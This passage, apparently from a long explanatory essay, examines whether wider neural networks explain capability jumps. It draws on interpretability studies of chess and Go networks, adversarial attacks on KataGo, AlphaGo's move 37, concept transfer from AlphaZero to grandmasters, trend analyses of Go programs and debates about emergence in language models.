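First, they patched activations from a slightly altered position into one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most influential of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect.

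They also found an attention head that passes information from this square back to the square where the first move lands. They blocked this connection by setting one of about 1.5 million attention values to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Blocking the other 4,095 connections in that head had much less effect. The network evidently uses information about a future move to choose its current one.

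A probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land. On an untrained copy of the network, it reached only 15%. The copy has the same width, so the gap must come from training.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the smaller network couldn't solve, so its failures don't show that look-ahead requires a large network. The smaller network might look ahead in easier positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The evidence of look-ahead was weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

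Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network looks up to seven moves ahead, four of them the player's own, including the first. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still higher than for an untrained network.

The head that mattered most in many three-move puzzles also affected longer sequences, but its importance depended on the type of position. Cruz tested puzzles with two good continuations as well. Disrupting the squares involved in one continuation often made the network play the other, which suggests it had evaluated both.

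This is more sophisticated than matching familiar shapes, and AlphaGo Zero's network may have learned something similar, since it also trained on the results of search. But nobody has shown that this ability depends on width. Each step of a calculation builds on earlier ones, so the number of layers may matter more. A useful test would compare two networks of equal depth but different widths on puzzles that researchers chose without using either network.

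### Ring-shaped groups

The concepts described so far can fail badly in unusual positions. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. In its best-known attack, the program lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often doesn't detect the danger until it can no longer save the ring.

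An ordinary probe would probably miss this problem. Most groups in real games don't form rings, so a network can represent safety accurately in nearly every test position and still lack a rule that works for all groups.

Wu's explanation is that the network counts eyes by passing information from stone to stone. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Suppose people in a line count the hats among them. Each person hears a total from one neighbour, adds one if wearing a hat, and passes it on. The last person gets the right answer. In a circle with one hat, the total returns to the person wearing it, who adds one again, so it grows with every round. Similarly, the network could count the single eye of a ring of stones two or more times. Groups with that many eyes are almost always safe in the training games, so the network predicts with great confidence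 that the ring is safe too.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, though Wu considered it more likely than not. He suspected that the network also miscounts liberties, but eyes should be easier to study because only the first two matter. He saw the same misjudgement in four programs that different teams had trained with AlphaZero's method, so it isn't specific to KataGo.

If the explanation is right, extra width wouldn't necessarily help. A wider network could record where each eye is and avoid counting it twice, but training would do little to teach it this unless rings appeared often enough in the data.

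In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three possible remedies: training on hand-made examples of such positions, repeated training against new attackers, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the original attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy. A transformer can connect distant points directly, without passing information from neighbour to neighbour, so its failure suggests either that Wu's explanation is incomplete or that networks need many more examples of rings to learn a reliable rule.

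## Whether the networks learned concepts that people lacked

Probes have found many human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network, though McGrath and colleagues stress that it was trained without human games. But if AlphaGo's representations gave it a new understanding of Go, they should also contain something that strong players didn't know, and the usual example is a single move.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which leaves the opponent more territory underneath. In return, the stone worked well with AlphaGo's earlier moves. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a blog post from the day of the game, points to move 15, which players normally save for much later, and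 move 29. Those two moves and the shoulder hit eventually gave AlphaGo about ten points of territory in that area.

AlphaGo's network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37 of the second game. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that no experienced human would ever have played it. But Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win. Such odds show that a move is unusual, but they don't show that it depends on a concept people lack.

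AlphaGo's search had to overcome this low estimate because the search bonus depends on the policy network's probability for each move. A move with a probability of 20% would need 1,999 visits before its bonus fell to that of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Bailey concludes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the value network and the rollouts must have given move 37 a very high value in the search. A small lead over the other moves might have been enough if the search ran long enough for the bonuses to fade. Either way, AlphaGo chose the move because of how it evaluated the resulting positions, despite the policy network's low estimate.

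Later programs rate move 37 as fairly ordinary. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. In the forum thread *what was so great about move 37*, Wu reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% without any search. This figure isn't directly comparable with AlphaGo's, because AlphaGo's network estimated what a person would play, while KataGo's estimates what its own search would choose. Wu adds that the move hardly changes KataGo's evaluation of the game, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves that were about as good.

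Wu also doubts that calculation was the hard part. The move involves no critical tactics, and the shapes it can lead to are easy to foresee. The difficulty is judging whether those shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Wu thinks Go programs are superhuman at this kind of judgement but differ from people only in degree, just as a top professional finds moves that a strong amateur wouldn't consider.

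During the match, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that professionals sometimes couldn't recognise AlphaGo's moves as powerful even after seeing them, because they lacked the knowledge to predict the consequences. He compared them to people in the 11th century, who couldn't have told from a diagram of an air conditioner that it would cool a house because they knew nothing about how pressure affects heat. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the loss at least partly invalidated his argument and that better programs would settle the matter within a few years.

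Wu's account supports part of this. He doubts that anyone can usefully explain move 37 in words, because it depends on an overall feeling for which positions are better. But he thinks players can acquire some of this feeling by practising with the programs, which an 11th-century reader could not do with a diagram. The programs' advantage is also uneven, since top professionals still occasionally calculate sharp tactical fights better than the best programs do.

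### AlphaGo Zero and the human-trained network

Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games. It predicted moves in professional games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the player built on it lost to AlphaGo Zero. The team thought this suggested that AlphaGo Zero's strategy was "qualitatively different to human play".

The result is weak evidence of new concepts. A program that plays better than professionals has to choose different moves when they make mistakes, even if it uses the same concepts. Many Go positions also offer several good moves, and a network trained on human games learns which one people usually play. AlphaGo Zero's network, which was trained without human games, still ranked the professional's move first about half the time.

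The two networks also had the same width. Whatever made AlphaGo Zero's play different must have come from its training.

### Counting dimensions in human and AlphaZero games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's chess network in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They fed the network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from games between strong human players. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations in several layers, meaning the number of dimensions the activations span, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

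| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7,616 | 730 | 728 |
| 19 (end of the main body) | 16,384 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| 20 (value output) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value output) | 256 | 86 | 88 |
| 23 (policy output) | 16,384 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

In layer 19, the representations of AlphaZero's games span 5% more dimensions than those of human games, so at least 412 directions appear only in AlphaZero's games. In layer 23, the difference is 3%. Layer 20 can't show any difference, because both sets of games fill all 64 of its dimensions. Schut and colleagues took the differences in layers 19 and 23 as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games.

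*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, answers two objections to this comparison. If the rank were higher for AlphaZero's games only because their positions were more varied, the rank of the input should be higher too, but it is slightly lower. The sample size didn't limit the rank, because there were more positions than dimensions in every layer.

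Neither reply is conclusive. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting the colours separately, and 64 squares. That makes 736 combinations of piece and square, excluding the squares where pawns can never stand. An input rank of about 730 may therefore be close to what any large collection of chess positions would produce, however varied it is.

The input rank also doesn't reflect unusual combinations of pieces. Suppose a knight often stands on one square and a bishop on another, but they are there at the same time only in some of AlphaZero's games and never in human games. The combination doesn't raise the rank of the input, because each piece appears on its square in both sets of games. But a neuron that responds only to the combination is inactive throughout the human games and active in some of AlphaZero's, so it can add a dimension to the layer. A person might still understand these unfamiliar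 positions perfectly well.

The sample had more positions than dimensions, so the number of positions didn't limit the rank, but adding more might still have raised it. A direction that matters in one position out of 50,000 would probably not appear in either set. Comparing two sets of human games, for example from different centuries, would be a useful control. If their ranks also differed by 5%, the gap between AlphaZero and people would be weak evidence that AlphaZero had learned concepts people lacked.

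Even if the extra directions do represent new concepts, width can't explain the difference between the two sets of games, because the same 256-channel network processed both. The network also had many unused dimensions. Even AlphaZero's own games used only about half of the 16,384 dimensions in layer 19, even though the rank counts directions with hardly any variation.

### Finding a direction for an unnamed concept

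Schut and colleagues then looked for individual concepts in these layers. They assumed that AlphaZero often chooses one line of play over another because a concept is more strongly present in it, and that some direction *v* in the layer represents this concept. To find the direction, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had also explored. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ those after *t* moves of a worse one, the method finds the *v* with

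the smallest Σ|*v*ᵢ| such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

Keeping the sum small sets most entries of *v* to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. A list of zeros would also satisfy the formula, so the calculation presumably requires some minimum difference. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off later, which gives *v* more conditions to meet.

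Finding such a direction proves little by itself. A line ten moves deep, with one worse line branching off at each of the first five moves, provides at most 50 comparisons. As with probes, a layer with 16,384 dimensions will almost always contain a direction that satisfies all 50, even if someone picked the preferred lines at random.

Schut and colleagues therefore tested the general approach on concepts that people had already labelled. In layer 19, the directions for particular pieces were correct in 99% of new comparisons, and those for Stockfish's concepts in 76%. Pushing the activations along the direction for a strategic theme could also help AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network uses at least some of these directions. Concepts without names have no such labels, so the team used three filters instead.

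They first selected only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.

The researchers then tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

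For the last filter, Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main directions in the human games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

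This test of novelty is lenient, because a concept passes if it can be reconstructed even slightly better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The test also favors AlphaZero's games, because the method derives each concept from lines that AlphaZero chose. A concept that people know well but use less often than AlphaZero does could therefore pass.

In the teaching test, the student was an earlier version of the same network, with the same number of channels. It hadn't yet learned the concept, but then learned it from examples without becoming any wider. So width alone hadn't produced the concept, even though the network was wide enough to represent it.

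### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four of the world's best chess players took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

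| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the new puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. The players may have learned AlphaZero's general style, or become better at guessing what kind of move would count as correct.

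One of the concepts involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the king's defences just enough for a queen sacrifice to work a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

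Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a weakness with a bishop is an old idea, and that the potentially new element is the slow, strategic queen sacrifice it makes possible. In their map of how this concept relates to concepts with human names, its strongest links were to space and recapturing. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies to a position and how much weight it gives them. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more quickly between sides of the board. Their definition of "superhuman knowledge" includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, so these examples qualify. But the examples don't show that AlphaZero represents anything for which people have no concepts.

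The method would also have trouble finding anything so alien. The teaching filter discarded concepts that were too difficult for the student network to learn from examples before any grandmaster saw them. The finding that people can learn AlphaZero's concepts therefore applies only to concepts the team selected for being easy to teach.

### What Go players learned from the programs

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, as saying after his 2017 loss to AlphaGo Master that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". Professionals began to adopt some of the programs' ideas within months, which suggests that the ideas were less remote than his remark implied.

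One example is the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has occupied. The textbook sequence secures the corner but strengthens the opponent outside it, so players considered the invasion unsuitable for the opening. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo invaded early but left out the last few exchanges of the sequence. This makes the corner a little less secure but gives the opponent less strength outside. The explanation uses only the concepts of "territory" and "influence", which every Go player knows. At least one professional had already tried the idea in an official game. Another, Kim Jiseok, had won a tournament game with AlphaGo's variation of a different corner sequence.

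*Computers and chess masters* reviews several studies of how the programs affected human play. The quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in 2017. It then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, which suggests that the programs caused the change. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that moves had also become more novel, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. However, they used a Go program to judge the decisions, so a player who copied the program's moves would score well without understanding them.

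Human players certainly copy the programs to some extent. In the thread about move 37, an average amateur says that some corner variations have disappeared at his level because players have heard those variations are bad, though the players lack the skill to see why. Wu suspects that new openings matter less than the constant feedback players get from reviewing their games with a program. A small advantage in the opening is valuable to a top program, but it rarely decides games between people because they make so many mistakes later.

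Human play was also becoming more like the programs' play long before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares human games from the past 300 years with the moves chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's more and more often over time, and the rate of matches rose steeply after 2017, when players could use such a program themselves. This pattern would be expected if people and programs were discovering the same things about Go at different speeds.

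Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024. The programs disturbed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly, much less dramatically than the burst of new openings in the early 20th century. Beheim calls the change incremental rather than revolutionary. But he measured only the first two moves of each game, when the board is almost empty. The judgement behind a move like AlphaGo's shoulder hit depends on the whole position, so a change in such judgement would hardly show up in his data.

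## Whether representations explain capability jumps

AlphaGo must have been a sudden gain to support the idea that large representations bring sudden gains. Whether it was depends on how fast Go programs were improving before it and how much of its lead came from extra hardware and staff.

### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Amateur grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each grade is worth roughly one stone. Professional grades are closer together in strength.

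*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less even over shorter periods. In the Ing Challenge, where the year's best program played strong teenage trainees, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall at all during a separate three-year period. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) reports that at the end of 1997, the leading program beat two of three trainees who gave it an 11-stone handicap.

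Grace attributes about half of the progress to better hardware. But according to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped from about 2000 to 2006, because Go programs, unlike chess programs, couldn't use them to keep searching further ahead. After a new form of tree search appeared in 2006, doubling the computation added something like 100 Elo points, though each further doubling added less.

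The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared AlphaGo with this trend in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said that the best programs had reached 4–5 dan by 2012 and that AlphaGo Fan, about four years later, was 4–5 stones stronger. He attributed one of those stones to more computation during play and concluded that AlphaGo Fan was close to the trend.

AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of the trend. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 level, and Christiano thought programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead. After allowing for its faster hardware and for the tendency of self-play ratings to exaggerate differences at the top, Christiano settled on about ten years, twice his estimate from earlier in the same conversation.

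AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in the history of technology, measures jumps in a similar way. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress and arrives 95 years early. The study counts a jump as substantial if at least ten years of progress arrive at once.

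By this standard, AlphaGo is a borderline case. No single version improved on its predecessor by ten years of progress at Christiano's rate. The two largest steps, from the older programs to AlphaGo Fan and from AlphaGo Lee to Master, each equal about six years. But all the steps together equal about 16 years, and DeepMind announced them within two. The change looks less sudden over a longer period. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to beating the best players.

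Go is not among the 21 case studies that AI Impacts completed. Those studies covered 38 trends, and 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress, but the researchers had picked cases that looked likely to contain one. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump that large. AlexNet, the 2012 image network that helped start the current wave of deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of earlier progress, although the comparison used only two years of earlier results. In chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, a four-year jump in 2008.

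The chess jump also shows how hardware can distort such records. Grace points out that the organisation behind the ratings moved to much faster computers at about the time a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists show a large jump for Rybka without a change of computers, so the program and the hardware probably both contributed.

### Hardware, staff and forecasts

The hardware behind Go programs varied even more. Computer-go.info lists an event in November 2014 where programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. Less than a year later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors.

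Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued that AlphaGo's advance was less sudden than it looked. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only about 250 Elo points stronger than the best older programs. That gap corresponds to winning about 80% of games, but it is only a little more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. Additional hardware took the same program from amateur to professional strength.

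The hardware used during play explains less of the later progress, since AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised processors, whereas AlphaGo Lee used 48. Training AlphaGo Zero still took millions of self-play games, which few other groups could have afforded.

Brundage also compares team sizes. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two people building a rival program. Facebook's program had still gained two or three grades in a few months with the help of neural networks, and a version of the older program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. Go programs were therefore already improving faster without DeepMind's resources.

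Experts disagreed about when a program would beat the best players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, expected it to take about another decade. About a year before AlphaGo's first win, the games researcher Michael Bowling said it would take five years at most. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita predicted superhuman play in four years by extending the trend, and Brundage says he was off by one year.

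Yamashita's forecast is evidence that extrapolation could predict when programs would overtake people. But he may have been lucky, because the trend slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks an updated forecast would probably have given a later date. Yamashita also didn't forecast how far ahead of people AlphaGo Zero would be soon afterwards.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on what AlphaGo shows

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky called it a sign that advanced AI might be near. He thought AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. To him, this showed that new algorithms can raise capabilities suddenly, even when AI systems aren't improving themselves.

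The AlphaGo paper said only that people thought such a win was at least a decade away, which describes expectations rather than the trend. By Christiano's figures, the version that beat Fan Hui was close to the trend. Yudkowsky's description fits AlphaGo Zero much better than the program he was writing about.

In 2016 Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks were starting to generalise the way the human brain does. After AlphaGo Zero, he emphasised that a simpler design played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. He didn't attribute AlphaGo's gains to large representations.

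In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI but "broke trends on Go performance". A system can have nearly all the necessary parts and still achieve very little. For example, scientists had an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before they had a critical one, but those early piles produced hardly any useful power.

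Christiano replies that Go programs could improve so much because there had been "extremely little investment" in them. Grace's survey supports this, since individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the programs. When many companies compete over a valuable technology, they tend to make each improvement as soon as it becomes possible, so few large gains remain for one team to make at once. Christiano compares modern AI to industries such as semiconductors and expects big jumps to become rarer as more money goes into AI.

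Yudkowsky also objected that measuring in stones might make the gap between strong amateurs and top professionals look small, and he suspected that someone had chosen the measure afterwards to make progress look smooth. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress predated AlphaGo.

AI Impacts' case studies give Christiano some support. Among 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 13 contained a jump of at least ten years. Among six measures closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, only two contained a jump that large, and neither reached a hundred years. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released for their weight, but they did not clearly give more explosive power for the money. Six measures are too few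 to establish a rule, especially as the researchers didn't choose them at random.

Christiano's reply depends on what counts as one field, which is hard to decide. Few people were trying to build heavier-than-air aircraft when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on balloons and airships. AI as a whole is now crowded, but an important advance could still come from a part of it that few people work on.

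The argument in this debate closest to the claim about width is about brain size. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the argument that if brain size is the main difference between people and other apes, then a modest increase in size brought enormous new abilities. Larger AI systems might then gain new abilities just as quickly.

One objection is that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so these abilities could appear suddenly as a by-product, whereas AI companies deliberately work towards useful abilities. Another is that if extra hardware brought such large gains, companies would already be using as much of it as they could long before AI matched people. AI Impacts finds the argument weak but thinks further research could strengthen it. Yudkowsky thinks the first objection is too quick, because the human case shows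 that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. Even if the argument were sound, it would not show that width in particular caused the gains, because a larger brain has both more neurons and more connections.

### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. This is the sense of "qualitatively new" that depends on failed extrapolation.

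*Large Language Models and Emergence* gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the way a task is scored can create such jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^10. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from 11% to 60%.

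| Success at each step | Success at all 10 steps | Success at all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy at each step rises from 95% to 99% gets somewhat better at the short task, but seems to gain the ability to do the long one almost from nothing. Where the apparent threshold falls depends on the task, as it did for the simulated neurons that had to ignore every other stimulus.

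The apparent acceleration in the addition results disappears if we work backwards in this way. If a sum has three digits and the model must get each one right independently, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is roughly one doubling, and going from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. Accuracy on whole sums rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling at first and then by 19, while accuracy per digit rises by about 19 and then by 13. Real errors in addition are unlikely to be independent, though, because a mistake in carrying affects the next digit.

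The jump still matters. Someone who needs correct sums can't use a model that gets 8% of them right, but may find one that gets 80% right useful. However, anyone who had followed the accuracy per digit could have predicted the improvement, so Schaeffer's objection mainly weakens the claim that such gains are unpredictable.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed this for only some of the abilities Wei's team listed, and later studies have questioned how general the finding is. Some abrupt changes also appear in measures that give partial credit. A language model's loss, for example, depends on the probability the model gives to the correct word, so small improvements change it. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study in which the loss fell unusually fast while the network was acquiring an internal representation of syntax. In the toy model of superposition, the slope of the loss also changes at the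 width where every feature fits, though the loss doesn't jump there.

Krakauer and colleagues also describe unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on double descent in image networks. At the network size where the error peaked, the statistical pattern in the weights changed mathematical form. This change links network size, internal organisation and performance more closely than a test score can. But the peak moves with the amount of training data, so it doesn't mark a fixed critical width.

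Another explanation is that larger models are better at following instructions and using examples in their prompts. If so, many separate abilities may seem to appear at the same model size because they all depend on this skill, which may improve steadily.

### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues object that even a real jump in a test score isn't enough to show emergence. In physics, emergence means that a system organises itself so that a much simpler description predicts its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure, without following each molecule. The change to this simpler description doesn't have to be abrupt.

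They say the term usually applies when a system meets at least some of five conditions:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly at a critical point, and the new state allows a new description.
- The system uses a compressed internal representation to work more accurately or efficiently.
- It finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities.
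- It can use what it learned for one task on others.

The conditions are harder to apply to a trained network than to water. Training adjusts every weight to fit the data, so a new ability may come from the data rather than from a new organisation of the network. Similarly, an unfinished computer program may do nothing until someone adds the last line. Its performance then jumps, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call this emergence.

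They also question the comparison with phase transitions in physics. When water freezes, a single quantity, temperature, controls the change. The "scale" of a language model combines its parameters and its training data, which are both complicated. This also makes it hard to attribute the gains of larger models to width.

Krakauer and colleagues' best-known example of possible emergence in a language model is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which had formed without any increase in the network's size. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because a later study described the supposed model of the board as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. They also consider the evidence weak that the network needs this representation to predict legal moves.

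Leela Zero's ladder channel may partly meet their standard, because a single number per board point carries most of a distant stone's effect on the move. But the channel is unreliable on unusual ladders, so it is a poor general theory of ladders.

This definition almost reverses the claim about dimension, because if emergence means a simpler description, it should reduce the number of quantities needed to describe what the network is doing. The two can still be compatible, since a network may need many channels to calculate a simple summary, as Leela Zero does for ladders. In that case, the extra width is useful as working space but isn't itself the new understanding.

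The definition is also less helpful for judging how suddenly AI might become useful or dangerous. A system could suddenly get much better at writing computer viruses without meeting any of the five conditions. Its internal organisation would help to explain the improvement, but the consequences for other people would be the same whether or not it met the conditions.

### Gains since 2024

Recent progress is another way to test the link with dimension. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of AI capabilities. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is a change in the rate of progress rather than a single jump.

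Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that it surpassed. More training compute therefore can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 probably did better partly because OpenAI trained it to work through difficult problems at length before answering, whereas GPT-4.5 answers directly. The first widely available models of this kind appeared in late 2024, soon after the acceleration began. The timing fits this explanation, but other training methods and data were changing too.

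Training compute is also a poor guide to width, because for a given design it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. With four times the compute, a company could double the network's width, which gives it about four times as many parameters, or keep the width the same and train on four times as much text. OpenAI hasn't published the widths of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so wider layers may have helped a great deal or not at all.

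### From a wider layer to a capability jump

Width explains a capability jump only if the same system meets several conditions. A wider layer must represent something that a narrower one cannot, and the network must use it. This must improve performance abruptly, in a way we would not expect from smaller networks. The gain must also be large compared with earlier progress, even after we allow for data, computation and search.

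| Step | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A wider layer represents something new | Wider toy models represent more features until all of them fit | A Go or language network in which a concept appears only above a certain width |
| The network uses it | Changing one channel in Leela Zero changes how it plays ladders | The same test on networks of different widths |
| Performance improves abruptly | Some networks suddenly start solving new examples late in training | A jump at a critical width, measured with a score that gives partial credit |
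| Small networks gave no warning | Nobody expected some language models' abilities | A failed forecast, made in advance, for networks that differ only in width |
| The gain is large compared with earlier progress | AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend | A reason to credit width, since AlphaGo Lee had just as many channels |

Researchers have found evidence for parts of this chain, but in different systems, so the explanation is incomplete. For example, a toy model gains features as it gets wider, but we can't infer from this whether the ladder channel would disappear from a narrower Leela Zero.

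An experiment on Go networks could connect the first three steps. Researchers would train networks of many widths, keeping depth, data and search the same, and look for a concept that appears only in the wider ones. They would then remove that concept from a wide network, changing as little else as possible. If the network then played only as well as the narrower ones, the concept would explain its advantage. If it played almost as well as before, the extra width must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the network easier to train.
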